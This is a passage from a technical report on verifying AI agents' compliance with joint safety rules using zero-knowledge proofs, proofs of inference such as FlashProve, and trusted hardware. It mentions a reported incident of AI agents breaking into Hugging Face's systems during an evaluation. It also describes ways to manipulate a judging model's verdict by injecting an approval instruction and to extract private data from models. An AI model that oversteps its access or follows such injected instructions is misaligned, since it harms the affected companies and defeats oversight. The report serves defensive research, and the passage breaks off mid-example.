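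In an application described by Ozdemir and Boneh, three banks prove that a customer's deposits exceed the customer's debts by some threshold. Ozdemir and Boneh give a proving time of 165 seconds for about 2,900 transactions. That time probably assumes that most of the banks are honest, since the paper's figures for two provers without that assumption imply more than eight minutes. Each transaction needs about 364 equations, 300 of which only confirm that the transaction matches the bank's hash commitment. Counted the same way, the power line would need fewer than a thousand equations, which suggests a proving time of around half a second.

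*Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the overhead of opening hash commitments by connecting joint proofs directly to Pedersen-type commitments. In a realistic application, the method was 18 to 55 times faster than the earlier one and needed 0.2% of the communication. It also lets a group split a proof into parts, so that each party helps only with the parts involving its data. The shared commitments guarantee that the parts refer to the same numbers.

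Bünz and colleagues describe a simpler joint protocol that merges the parties' own range proofs into one without any party revealing its numbers to the others. The companies could use it to show that no draw is negative, but not that the total is at most 100.

As with other joint computations, one company can block a joint proof by refusing to take part. The systems that Ozdemir and Boneh tested also need a trusted setup, a one-time preparation that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so rival companies would have to run the setup jointly as well. Bulletproofs do not need a trusted setup.

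In return, outsiders can verify the answer, and the commitments remain as evidence. Ozdemir and Boneh suggest that an investigator could later order the parties to open them, which gives each party a reason to commit to accurate data.

### Proofs along a chain of delegated tasks

AI agents often pass parts of a task to other agents, which may delegate them further. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes attaching a proof at each step.

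1. Whoever issues the task gives the first agent a signed credential, which contains a commitment to the rules for that task.
2. When the agent delegates work, it attaches a proof that the content it passes on satisfies those rules, without disclosing the content to the verifier.
3. The next agent checks the proof against the commitment in the credential before it continues.

A made-up result passes this check as long as it has the permitted form. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that making the proofs could cause unacceptable delays. They have published a design with no measurements.

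The proofs also accumulate, because each agent adds its own to the message. Gopalakrishna suggests merging them where the chain crosses a trust boundary, such as the one between a firm's trading desk and its risk team. This speeds up verification but gives a less detailed audit record. With recursive proofs, each agent would prove that its own step follows the rules and that it has verified a valid proof for the previous step. The last proof would then cover the whole chain and stay the same size however long the chain is. Budzyn and colleagues leave recursive proofs to future work.

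If every limit comes from one source, proofs for the separate steps can enforce a joint limit. Suppose an agent may spend $100 and gives $60 to one helper and $30 to another. It commits to both amounts. It chose them, so it can prove that both amounts and the remainder, 100 − 60 − 30, are non-negative. The helpers do the same with any money they pass on, and every agent proves that it spends no more than it has left. Together, these proofs show that total spending is at most $100, without revealing to outsiders how the agents divided it. The verifier must record what each agent has already spent, or a helper could spend the same $60 twice.

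The power line has no such source, because none of the three companies gets its power from another. The companies could appoint a coordinator to hand out secret budgets in this way. Competitors would no longer see each other's budgets, but the coordinator would know them all.

### Hiding the rule instead of the action

The Gateway hides a number and makes the rule public. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) is a draft standard for keeping the rules secret instead. It is written for Ethereum, a public blockchain on which programs can hold and move money. Its example is a card company's fraud rules, which would help fraudsters if published. The operator of a secret rule set publishes a commitment to it. Before an agent acts, the operator supplies a proof that the rules allow that action. A program on the blockchain checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is invalid,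 expired or already used.

The draft requires an interpreter, a fixed circuit that takes the rules as secret data and applies them to the action, so the verifying program stays the same when the rules change. Proofs would be faster to make if the operator translated each rule set into its own circuit, but every change to the rules would then require a new verifying program on each blockchain. dvelton's *AgentProof* uses a method similar to the draft's in a small demonstration that hides both the rules and the log of the agent's actions. It makes real proofs in a web browser, but its trusted setup is only for testing and is not secure.

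| Proposal | What stays secret | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna, Proof Gateway | A number | Measurements of running code |
| Adapala and Alugubelly, Aegis | An agent's data and reasoning | Simulation with assumed proof times |
| Budzyn and colleagues | The content of a delegated task | Design only |
| Fatonie and colleagues, ERC-8354 | The rules | Reference code, no timings |
| dvelton, AgentProof | The rules and the action log | Working demonstration |

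The tests for ERC-8354's blockchain program use a stand-in that does not check real proofs. The reference code includes a real interpreter circuit, which takes the rules as secret input. According to the draft, this circuit ties each proof to one action, one permitted user and one use. The draft's list of requirements that the circuit enforces does not include evaluating the rules, so it is unclear how much of the interpreter is finished.

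Even a complete version would prove only that the operator applied the rules it had committed to. Fatonie and colleagues point out that an operator could commit to the rule "always allow" and always produce valid proofs. They suggest that operators show their rules privately to an auditor, who can check them against the public commitment. Each proof also covers only one agent's action. To enforce a cap on several agents, the interpreter would need the other agents' actions as secret inputs, and the operator making the proof would see them all.

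## Can a secret policy be proved safe and shown to be the one acting?

A range proof covers one number. If company A proves that its agent draws at most 50 megawatts this hour, it needs another proof for the next hour. A range proof also can't cover a promise about the future, such as eventually returning borrowed power. A proof about the policy itself would cover every action the policy can choose. But because the policy is secret, a company could prove that one program is safe and then run another.

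The owner therefore needs two proofs about the same commitment. A *safety proof* shows that the committed policy satisfies a rule, and an *origin proof* shows that a particular action came from that policy. So far, safety proofs work only for small programs and small neural networks, while researchers have built origin proofs for a language model with 400 billion parameters.

### Model checking in zero knowledge

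A model checker, like the one Farooq and Iqbal used for drones, normally needs a full description of the system. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how the owner can keep that description secret. The rule is public, and so is a certificate, an object anyone can check to confirm that a system obeys the rule. The owner commits to the system and proves in zero knowledge that the certificate is valid for it. ARIA supported this work through another of its programmes, Safeguarded AI.

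Suppose a company's agent may draw extra power when the line has room, but must not keep it forever. Its secret policy is to keep the extra power for at most three hours. The policy has four states: normal, and extra power with three, two or one hours left. The certificate is a *ranking function*, which gives each state a number: 0 for normal, and the number of hours left for the others. Every move from an extra-power state must lead to a state with a smaller number. The numbers are whole and never go below zero, so they cannot keep falling, and the agent must eventually return to normal.

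From normal, the agent may jump back to 3, because the rule forbids only a stay that never ends. (The full method pairs the system with an automaton that looks for violations, much like the machine that monitored bank transfers, and ranks each pair of states.)

For a rule such as "never draw more than 33 megawatts", the owner has less to prove. The certificate assigns an infinite rank to every state that breaks the rule or could lead to a violation. The owner then proves that the system starts in a state with a finite rank and that no move leads from a finite rank to an infinite one.

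Berrang and colleagues offer two ways to make the proof. The *explicit-state* scheme lists every possible move. Four states allow 16 moves, counting moves from a state to itself, and six of these would break the certificate, such as going from one hour left back to three. Both sides can list these six from public information. The owner encodes its policy as a polynomial that equals 1 at the points representing moves the policy makes and 0 at the points representing all other moves. It then commits to the polynomial and proves that it equals 0 at the six forbidden points. The verifier learns that the policy makes none of those six moves, but not which of the other ten it makes. However, the public certificate reveals that no stay lasts more than three hours.

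The explicit-state proof is tiny for a system of any size, but the work needed to produce it grows with the square of the number of states. A system with 4,000 states has 16 million conceivable moves between states. The scheme also needs a trusted setup.

The *symbolic* scheme avoids the list. It requires a policy written as linear inequalities between whole numbers. Let h be the hours left now and h′ the hours left after the next move. The secret policy contains the inequality h′ ≤ h − 1. A move that broke the certificate would satisfy h ≤ h′. Adding the two gives

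h + h′ ≤ h + h′ − 1,

or 0 ≤ −1, so no such move exists. A theorem known as Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever linear inequalities have no common solution, some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction like this one. Here both multipliers are 1. The owner commits to its secret inequalities and to the multipliers, and proves that the sum comes out as a contradiction. The work is the same whether the agent may keep the power for three hours or three million. A real system has hundreds or thousands of such conditions, which the scheme combines into one using random weights.

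### How large a system can this handle?

Berrang and colleagues tested both schemes on three standard protocols: one that opens a connection between two computers, one that gives a device its network address, and a scheduler that lets several processes take turns. For each, they proved that nothing waits forever.

The explicit-state scheme handled up to about 4,000 states within two hours. For a system of about 3,600 states, listing the forbidden moves took 31 minutes, setup took three minutes, making the proof took one minute and checking it took 38 seconds. The verifier must also list the forbidden moves, which adds to its checking time. The symbolic scheme handled about two million states, taking 25 minutes to make the proof and three to check it. For a few hundred states, its prover took a minute, compared with two seconds for the explicit-state prover.

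The scheduler tests are the most relevant to joint rules because they involve several processes. With four processes, the symbolic proof took 68 minutes. With five, the number of conditions to prove grew from 13,746 to 38,427, and the program ran out of memory, although the system had only about 1,200 states.

Even in those tests, one prover knew the whole system, and Berrang and colleagues do not consider systems whose parts belong to different owners. An owner could still use their method to prove its own half of a contract. For example, the earlier promise to draw at most 50 megawatts if the other company has always done so is a temporal-logic statement about one agent and what it observes, so each company could prove its own version privately.

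Without such a contract, the owners would have to run the prover as a multiparty computation on the combined system. Two agents with 4,000 states each can have 16 million joint states, far more than either scheme has handled. The multiparty computation would also add overhead.

A valid safety proof also doesn't show that the committed system does anything. A company could commit to a policy with no moves, whose polynomial is 0 everywhere. This policy would pass the explicit-state check because it never makes a forbidden move, and the company could then run a different policy of its choice.

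### Safety properties of neural networks

Trained policies are usually neural networks, which have no short list of states. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove the *local robustness* of such networks while keeping their parameters secret. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if changing each number in x₀ by at most ε does not change the category the network assigns. For example, a typing error in a patient's symptoms should not change the patient's predicted risk.

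Their method proves a more general statement, that a weighted sum of the network's outputs stays below a limit for every input near x₀. A budget can also be written this way. If a network's output is a power draw, its owner could prove that the draw never exceeds 33 megawatts when the sensor readings are within a certain distance of the usual ones. Three such proofs from three companies would show that the total stays within the line's limit as long as the readings stay in those ranges.

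The proof bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. A common kind of artificial neuron outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For z between −1 and 3, the output is never below 0 and never above ¾(z + 1). Once every neuron is replaced with a pair of lines like these, limits on the network's input can be carried forward layer by layer to give limits on its output. Finding good lines can take a long search, so the owner does this outside the proof and proves only that the chosen lines are valid, which takes four inequalities for each pair.

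PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, can prove local robustness for a network with 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, and the verifier can check the proof in ten seconds. PANDA can also prove fairness. According to Zhong and colleagues, earlier zero-knowledge work on fairness supported only networks with about 100 parameters.

Each of these proofs covers the neighbourhood of one input. To cover every state its agent might meet, a company would need many proofs or a very wide neighbourhood. Over a wide neighbourhood, the lines approximate the neurons poorly, so the calculated limit may be 60 megawatts even though the network never draws more than 30. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correct outputs, since a network that gives every patient the same wrong diagnosis is robust.

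### Proving which model answered

For a neural network, an origin proof is a *proof of inference*. The owner publishes a commitment to the model's weights, runs the model on an input, and proves that the committed weights produce the stated output.

Such proofs are feasible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose a prover claims that

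A × B = C, with A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and C = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, say (1, 10), and multiplies B by it to get (65, 87). Multiplying A by that result gives (239, 543). Multiplying C by (1, 10) also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If any entry of C were wrong, the two results would almost certainly differ for numbers picked at random from a large range. For matrices with thousands of rows, this takes a tiny fraction of the work of a full multiplication. Proofs of inference run more elaborate checks of this kind on committed numbers, so the verifier never sees the weights. For steps that are not multiplications, the prover typically shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

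Anthropic released the largest measured example, FlashProve, in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

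FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 AI chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The owner also spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

Making the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model with vLLM, a common serving program, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with the time vLLM takes to read a prompt. The main test covered only one generated token per request, though checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the speed.

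Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's rate, the same proof would take about nine seconds. The remaining overhead would be too high for a chat service that had to prove every reply, but a company whose agent sets its draw once an hour could easily handle it.

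### What FlashProve does not cover

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which is less than two pages of text. An agent that reads an order book and a day's messages before choosing a draw needs far more. It also works only for mixture-of-experts models like Maverick, in which each token passes through a small part of the network.

Ticong's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always chooses the highest-scoring token. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds constantly, and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A more lenient setting allows some deviations but does not prove how the text was produced. An owner could avoid this problem by running the whole-number version as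 its actual policy. Because that version always chooses the highest-scoring token, there would also be no random numbers to fix in advance.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle for joint constraints. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Infobae the verifier needs both the question and the answer. On the power line, the question would contain the company's order book and the answer would be its power draw, and the company wants to hide both. A suitable proof would have to accept cryptographic commitments to the question and answer instead of the values themselves.

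The verifier also has to know which model the commitment stands for. Ticong points out that customers must get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. If they get it from the service they are checking, they have no independent way to identify the model. FlashProve proves the protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but the proof does not automatically cover the fast C++ checking program.

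### Other proofs of inference

*DeepProve*, by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), covers every token a model generates. It proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, both far smaller than Maverick. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. Gailly and colleagues describe an earlier system, zkGPT, as a partial implementation for a single token.

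*NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of the model and links the layers with a chain of hashes. Once the model has run, separate machines can prove the layers in parallel. Checking a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) also splits the model, but merges the pieces into one proof of constant size. It describes the design as capable of supporting DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but this is a claim about scale, not a measured speed.

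FlashProve's short context may be the easiest of its limits to remove. *Sable* (2026) proved inference over an input of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds, although it does not yet have a zero-knowledge mode. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable announced a limit of 16,000 tokens and labelled its measurements alpha results. Infobae reports that Attestable has not published its code.

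### Cheaper checks

Owners who can show the verifier more can use methods that need less computation. TOPLOC and similar methods record a fingerprint of a model's intermediate values as it runs, or repeat the run with the same random numbers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that for these methods the verifier needs the weights, the unencrypted input and the random seed used to choose tokens. Rival companies would not give each other any of these, though they might give them to an auditor.

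CommitLLM, which the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems developed with LambdaClass, has a similar restriction because it was designed for models whose weights are public. The provider runs the model normally, commits to what it did, and answers audits afterwards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every step of a calculation and opens a random selection. The researchers tested it on Llama-2-7B and other models. It avoids the computation needed for a full proof, but each opened entry shows the verifier part of the calculation.

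*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds verification, with little extra computation, to inference that is already private through multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption. Both methods slow the model down considerably, so the check has low overhead only for someone who would use one of them anyway.

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to combine random selection with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its model with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and then commits to the calculation. A hash of that commitment selects random parts of the calculation, and the provider proves that each one is correct to within normal rounding. The provider also commits to the hidden instructions and the key used for the model's random choices.

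By default, the method aims to catch a provider that did at least half of the calculation wrongly. Each randomly chosen part has at least an even chance of exposing the error, so the chance of missing it after checking 105 parts is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider retries 2⁶⁴ times, its chance of ever succeeding is about 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. The method runs three sets of these checks, for 315 parts in all. Catching errors in a tenth of the calculation takes 2,073 parts and 6.6 times as much work.

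That tolerance makes sense for catching a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but not for enforcing safety rules. By default, a provider may replace almost half of the tokens in a reply. A company on the power line needs to replace only one, changing "45" to "35". Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from what the method protects against. The evidence is also early. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds with 153 parts, and Song has not yet completed the argument that this version is zero-knowledge.

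### Joining the two proofs

Suppose a company has committed to a policy π, and S is the agreed range of states. Two statements about the commitment would then be enough to keep the company's action within its budget:

- *Safety*: for every state s in S, π(s) ≤ 33.
- *Origin*: a = π(s) for some state s in S.

The action a is therefore at most 33. If the origin proof uses a commitment to a, the other companies can use the same commitment in a joint check without learning a.

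The chain is unnecessary for a simple limit like this, because a range proof can show within milliseconds that a ≤ 33, whatever policy produced it. The chain is useful for rules that can't be checked from a single action, such as returning extra power. It also helps when agents can't wait for a proof before each action, because their owners can prove safety in advance and supply origin proofs later, perhaps for a random sample of actions. Sampling requires fewer proofs, but it would probably miss a company that switched policies for only one hour.

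For very small policies, the explicit-state scheme of Berrang and colleagues has most of what is required for the chain. Its polynomial equals 1 at each real move, so an owner could prove that the polynomial equals 1 at the move its agent just made. A policy with no moves would fail this test. The simplest version would reveal the move, and hiding it would require a more complicated proof. Berrang and colleagues leave open what happens to the commitment before and after the safety proof.

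Combining the two kinds of proof also seems feasible for small neural networks. PANDA and the proofs of inference both commit to a network's weights and round its numbers to integers. A network with 2.9 million parameters is tiny by the standards of inference proofs. The two programs would have to use the same commitment and exactly the same rounding, or the network proved safe would differ slightly from the one that acts. None of these papers combines the two.

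### Why large models do not have both proofs

| Proof | Kind | Size of system tested | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berrang and colleagues, explicit-state | Safety | 3,600 states | 35 minutes, including setup and the list | 38 seconds, after the list |
| Berrang and colleagues, symbolic | Safety | 2 million states | 25 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Zhong and colleagues, PANDA | Safety near one input | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
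| FlashProve | Origin | 400 billion parameters | 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds |

Maverick has about 140,000 times as many parameters as PANDA's largest network. The gap looks even larger when measured in states, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵¹²⁰ possible inputs of 1,024 tokens. The symbolic scheme does not list states, but it needs a policy written as linear rules, and the number of linear cases in a neural network can double with every neuron.

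A zero-knowledge proof of safety hides an argument that the owner already has, and nobody has such an argument for a large language model, so faster cryptography would not close this gap. Anyone could try to prove Maverick safe without cryptography, because its weights are available to download. A rule like "never draw more than 33 megawatts" is precise, but for many others, such as "never help another agent deceive the grid operator", nobody can even write the specification.

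Knowing which model acted is therefore not evidence that it is safe. FlashProve can confirm that a reply came from a dangerous model as easily as from a harmless one, but it can also connect a reply to earlier tests of the model. Infobae reports that Anthropic wants independent evaluators to be able to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, and regulators to be able to enforce a list of approved models. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, developers also have a reason to want such proofs, which would reveal tampering by insiders. But tests cover only a sample of situations, and a model that passes them when tested alone may still behave unsafely with other agents.

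Instead of proving a large model safe, owners can train a decision tree to imitate it, as Farooq and Iqbal did for their drones, and let the tree choose the actions. A tree is made up of comparisons, which suits the symbolic scheme, but it will sometimes choose worse actions than the model.

The other option is to put a small filter between the model and the outside world, like Muruaga's gateway or the software that corrects a robot's velocity. The model proposes a power draw, and the filter reduces it if necessary. The owner then has to prove only that the filter is safe and that the action came from it, so the model can change every week without a new safety proof. This works for megawatts, distances and the order of payments, where a few lines of arithmetic are enough to identify an unsafe action. A filter for deceptive messages would need to understand language, and would probably be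 another large model that nobody can prove safe.

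## What changes if trusted hardware or a trusted model does the check?

Joint checks would need far less cryptography if rival companies had one computer that they all trusted. Each company on the power line would send it a planned draw, and the computer would announce only "safe" or "unsafe". A trusted execution environment is meant to provide such a computer without anyone having to trust the machine's operator. It is fast enough to run a language model, which could apply rules that nobody knows how to write as equations.

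### How the three companies would use it

Suppose a cloud provider runs the machine, and the companies have agreed on a short program that adds three draws and compares the total with 100.

1. *Measurement.* When the provider loads the program, the processor computes a hash of it. Each company has compiled the same source code and knows what the hash should be.
2. *Signed report.* The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the environment. Each company sends a fresh random number. The processor returns a report containing the program's hash, the random number and the program's public key, signed with a key built into the chip.
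3. *Key release.* Company A has already encrypted its draw of 40 with a key of its own. If the report is valid and the hash matches, A encrypts that key with the program's public key and sends it.
4. *Evaluation.* The program decrypts 40, 35 and 20, finds that the total is 95, and signs the word "safe". The provider sees only encrypted data going in and one word coming out.
5. *Deletion.* The program erases the draws and stops.

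The random number in the second step prevents the provider from passing off an old report as a new one (Duddu and He, 2026, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*). The last step partly answers ARIA's complaint that nobody can confirm a deletion, because the companies can read the program beforehand and see that it never stores the draws or sends them anywhere.

Deletion is harder to guarantee on the graphics chips (GPUs) that run large models. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) points out that, unlike protected processors, Nvidia's H100 and H200 do not keep data confidential in their own memory, and they have no mechanism to ensure that no data remains there after use. Operators have to isolate these chips and switch them off and on between uses.

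Ordinary code can also express rules that are awkward to turn into a circuit. For the two drones, a loop could compare their positions at every second of both flights. For two agents paying from a shared account, the program could run the approval rule on a combined list of both agents' actions, which no published cryptographic protocol seems to do. But every message passes through the provider's network, so a dishonest provider could delay one agent's messages and change the apparent order of events.

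### Speed

A language model runs much faster in a trusted execution environment than under secure multiparty computation. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which a trusted execution environment slows a model down by less than 7%. They also cite a system that ran LLaMA-7B, a small language model, under secure multiparty computation at about five minutes per token, so a 100-token answer would take over eight hours.

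Duddu and He ran three models of similar size on an Intel processor and an H100, both in their protected modes. Answering a question about a private document took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. Hashing a model's weights took about a minute but was needed only once. For each answer, the protected environment signed a statement linking it to the model, the question and the document. This lets a verifier check the answer's origin with much less computation than a proof of inference requires. The signatures added about 0.1% to the running time. This overhead fell to 0.005% or less when the chip certified a signing key inside the environment once and that key signed everything else.

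One signature can also cover the answers given to many parties. The program hashes each party's question and answer, hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, and signs that hash. With four parties, each needs only two of the other hashes to confirm that the signature covers its own answer, and it learns nothing about the other parties' answers.

| | Secure multiparty computation | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment |
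|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for a language model | About 5 minutes per token | 72 times the chip time (FlashProve) | Less than 7% extra time |
| Form of the rule | Circuit | Equations | Ordinary program |
| Who can check the result | Usually the participants | Anyone | Anyone who trusts the chip |
| Main basis of security | Mathematics, sometimes with a limit on collusion | Mathematics | The chip, its firmware and its site |

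Speed matters much less for the power line, where the cryptographic check already takes little computation. The companies would gain little from trusted hardware, and they would have to trust more people.

### What has to be trusted

A valid report protects the companies only if four things are sound.

- *The chip maker.* It certifies the signing keys in its chips. If it certified a key held by someone else, that person could sign false reports.
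- *The firmware.* This is the low-level software that sets up the protected environment. A flaw in it can expose every program that runs there.
- *The program.* Attestation confirms which program is running, but not that the program is correct. If the companies forgot to reject negative draws, the processor would faithfully attest to the faulty version.
- *The physical site.* Someone who can open the server may be able to attack the hardware directly.

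Where to put the machine is a particular problem when the companies are rivals. None of the three should host it, because the host would have physical access to it and a reason to look at the others' models, policies or data.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks showing that the security of trusted hardware depends heavily on the site where it runs. Two of them were WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Intel acknowledges that both could compromise data protected by SGX, one of its trusted execution environments, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

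Those two attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in October, also worked on newer servers and affected the latest protections from Intel and AMD. Nvidia's system for attesting GPUs depends on those protections, so the researchers could break that too, SecurityWeek reports. Duddu and He used an Intel environment with an Nvidia GPU. They exclude side-channel attacks from their analysis and assume the operator has suitable defences.

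All three attacks required physical access to the server. TEE.fail also required control of the operating system's kernel, according to a press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). An outsider would find that control hard to get, but a dishonest operator already has it. KU Leuven (2025) names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible sources of physical access, and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

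Intel and AMD said their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it did not plan to mitigate TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change the company's earlier position. In response to Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and said that a memory-encryption feature on some of its processors could help. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

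If an attestation key were stolen, the three companies' check could no longer be trusted to keep their draws private or to show whether the total is safe. The key's holder could use an unprotected computer to run a program that records the draws, and sign a report identifying it as the agreed program. The companies couldn't detect the deception from the report, so they would send their draws, and the program could answer "safe" whatever the total.

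Combining hardware with cryptography would reduce this risk. The companies could split their draws into secret shares and send the shares to three protected machines at separate sites, which would run the comparison as a multiparty computation. Breaking into one machine would reveal no draws, but the multiparty computation would slow the check again.

### A record of what ran

Hardware can also sign a record of an agent's ordinary work. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for such records. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it would govern the specification (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

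A TRACE record links the environment an agent ran in to the software that ran, the rules applied to it, the sensitivity of the data and the tools it used. The specification combines existing internet standards for the format of the claims, the roles of those who make and check them, and a public log that makes later changes detectable. Customers can therefore check records from different cloud providers in the same way. The reference software had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but this is a poor measure of how many organisations use it because automated systems often download software repeatedly.

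OPAQUE argues for TRACE by citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. It says written rules and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. A signed record would help investigators determine that, but it would not show that the controls were adequate. An agent can still do harm with approved software and permitted tools.

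The gap is wider for joint constraints, since the total can be unsafe even when three genuine records show that each agent kept to its own limit. The records would be more useful as inputs to a joint check. The program that adds the draws could require a valid record with each one, which would stop a company from submitting a figure from another program.

### Rules that cannot be written as formulas

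Suppose a courier's agent wants to postpone some deliveries, and a pharmacy's agent knows which parcels contain medicine and who is waiting for them. The two firms have agreed that neither will endanger the other's customers. The constraint is joint because the courier knows the new schedule and the pharmacy knows the patients. No short formula can define "endanger", because whether a delay endangers a patient depends on the medicine, the patient's condition and whether there is another supply nearby.

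Shumailov and colleagues propose a Trusted Capable Model Environment, in which a machine-learning model judges such cases. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a list of permitted outputs. Each then submits its private data, and the environment releases only the answer. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data in a way that would endanger customers if someone broke in. The model reads the business's code but can output only "YES" or "NO".

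The proposal has three requirements. The model must be stateless, so it keeps nothing from one case to the next. The environment must strictly control what information enters and leaves, in a way the parties can verify. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task. Shumailov and colleagues say all three are only partly achievable. A trusted execution environment can help with the first two, but it cannot make a model's judgement correct.

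Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a check that an ordinary program can do. They gave it a thousand random graphs, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. The model was right 35% of the time. It recognised 14% of the valid colourings, and 17% of those it approved were invalid. This was a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models. But they also noticed that it wrote correct checking code more often than it judged the colourings correctly. The parties should therefore not rely on a model to add megawatts, and should give it only the parts of a rule that they cannot program.

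### Agents that negotiate in private

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to selling an invention. A buyer wants to examine the invention before paying, but the seller worries that the buyer will copy it and walk away. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) offers some protection but can be hard to enforce. Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, where the agents can assess the invention and agree on a price without unconditionally revealing the invention to the buyer.

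The argument is based on an economic model, not a test of real agents. In the model, the arrangement still works despite a broad range of agent errors, as long as there are firm limits on what the agents can do. A budget cap limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay, and an acceptance threshold stops the seller's agent from giving the invention away. These limits are simple numbers, so an ordinary program can enforce them even if an agent's judgement fails completely.

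### Errors and manipulated inputs

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind. In the test closest to a joint constraint, several parties submitted private sets of short texts, and a model had to name the categories that appeared in every set. With the system's privacy protections on, the three models tested scored between 0.64 and 0.69 out of a perfect 1. One of them had scored 0.78 without the protections. Larger models would probably do better than these small ones, but these scores are much too low for enforcing a safety rule.

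The protections are necessary because a model can reveal its private inputs in its answers. When Duddu and He asked ordinary questions about a private document, the unprotected models repeated protected details in at most 2% of answers. Questions designed to extract those details raised the rate to between 57% and 100%. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced the rate to about 1%. Checking took 8.6 seconds per answer, and each rewrite took another 29.4 seconds.

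The true rate may be higher. An automatic tool selected which details to protect, and Duddu and He acknowledge that leaks of anything it missed do not count. They also used Qwen3-8B to look for subtler leaks, such as paraphrases, but the system's own checker is the same model, so both could easily miss the same paraphrases.

A joint safety check can avoid most of this problem by allowing only "safe" or "unsafe" as an answer, since neither can include a patient's name. But the courier could still manipulate the verdict, because it benefits from a "safe" answer and writes part of the model's input. It could add an instruction to approve the schedule, or describe a dangerous delay in reassuring terms. Duddu and He tested attacks that try to extract private data, but not attacks that try to change a verdict.

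Verification makes such manipulation easier because the parties generally need a model with public weights to check which model is running. Shumailov and colleagues note that an attacker with the weights can search for misleading inputs offline. The courier could try thousands of descriptions on its own copy and submit only the one that works.

### Putting a bound on an unreliable judgement

If a model's judgement can be wrong, a monitor can treat it as a probability instead of a fact. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calls such judgements probabilistic predicates. Its monitor calculates the highest possible probability that an action breaks a rule and blocks the action if this exceeds an agreed limit.

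In one example, an agent runs file A through a tool that removes confidential data, combines the result with file B and tries to send it to an outsider. A classifier gives a 90% chance that A is confidential and a 20% chance that B is. The tool fails 10% of the time. The message leaks confidential data if B is confidential, or if A is confidential and the tool fails.

Two inequalities give the worst case:

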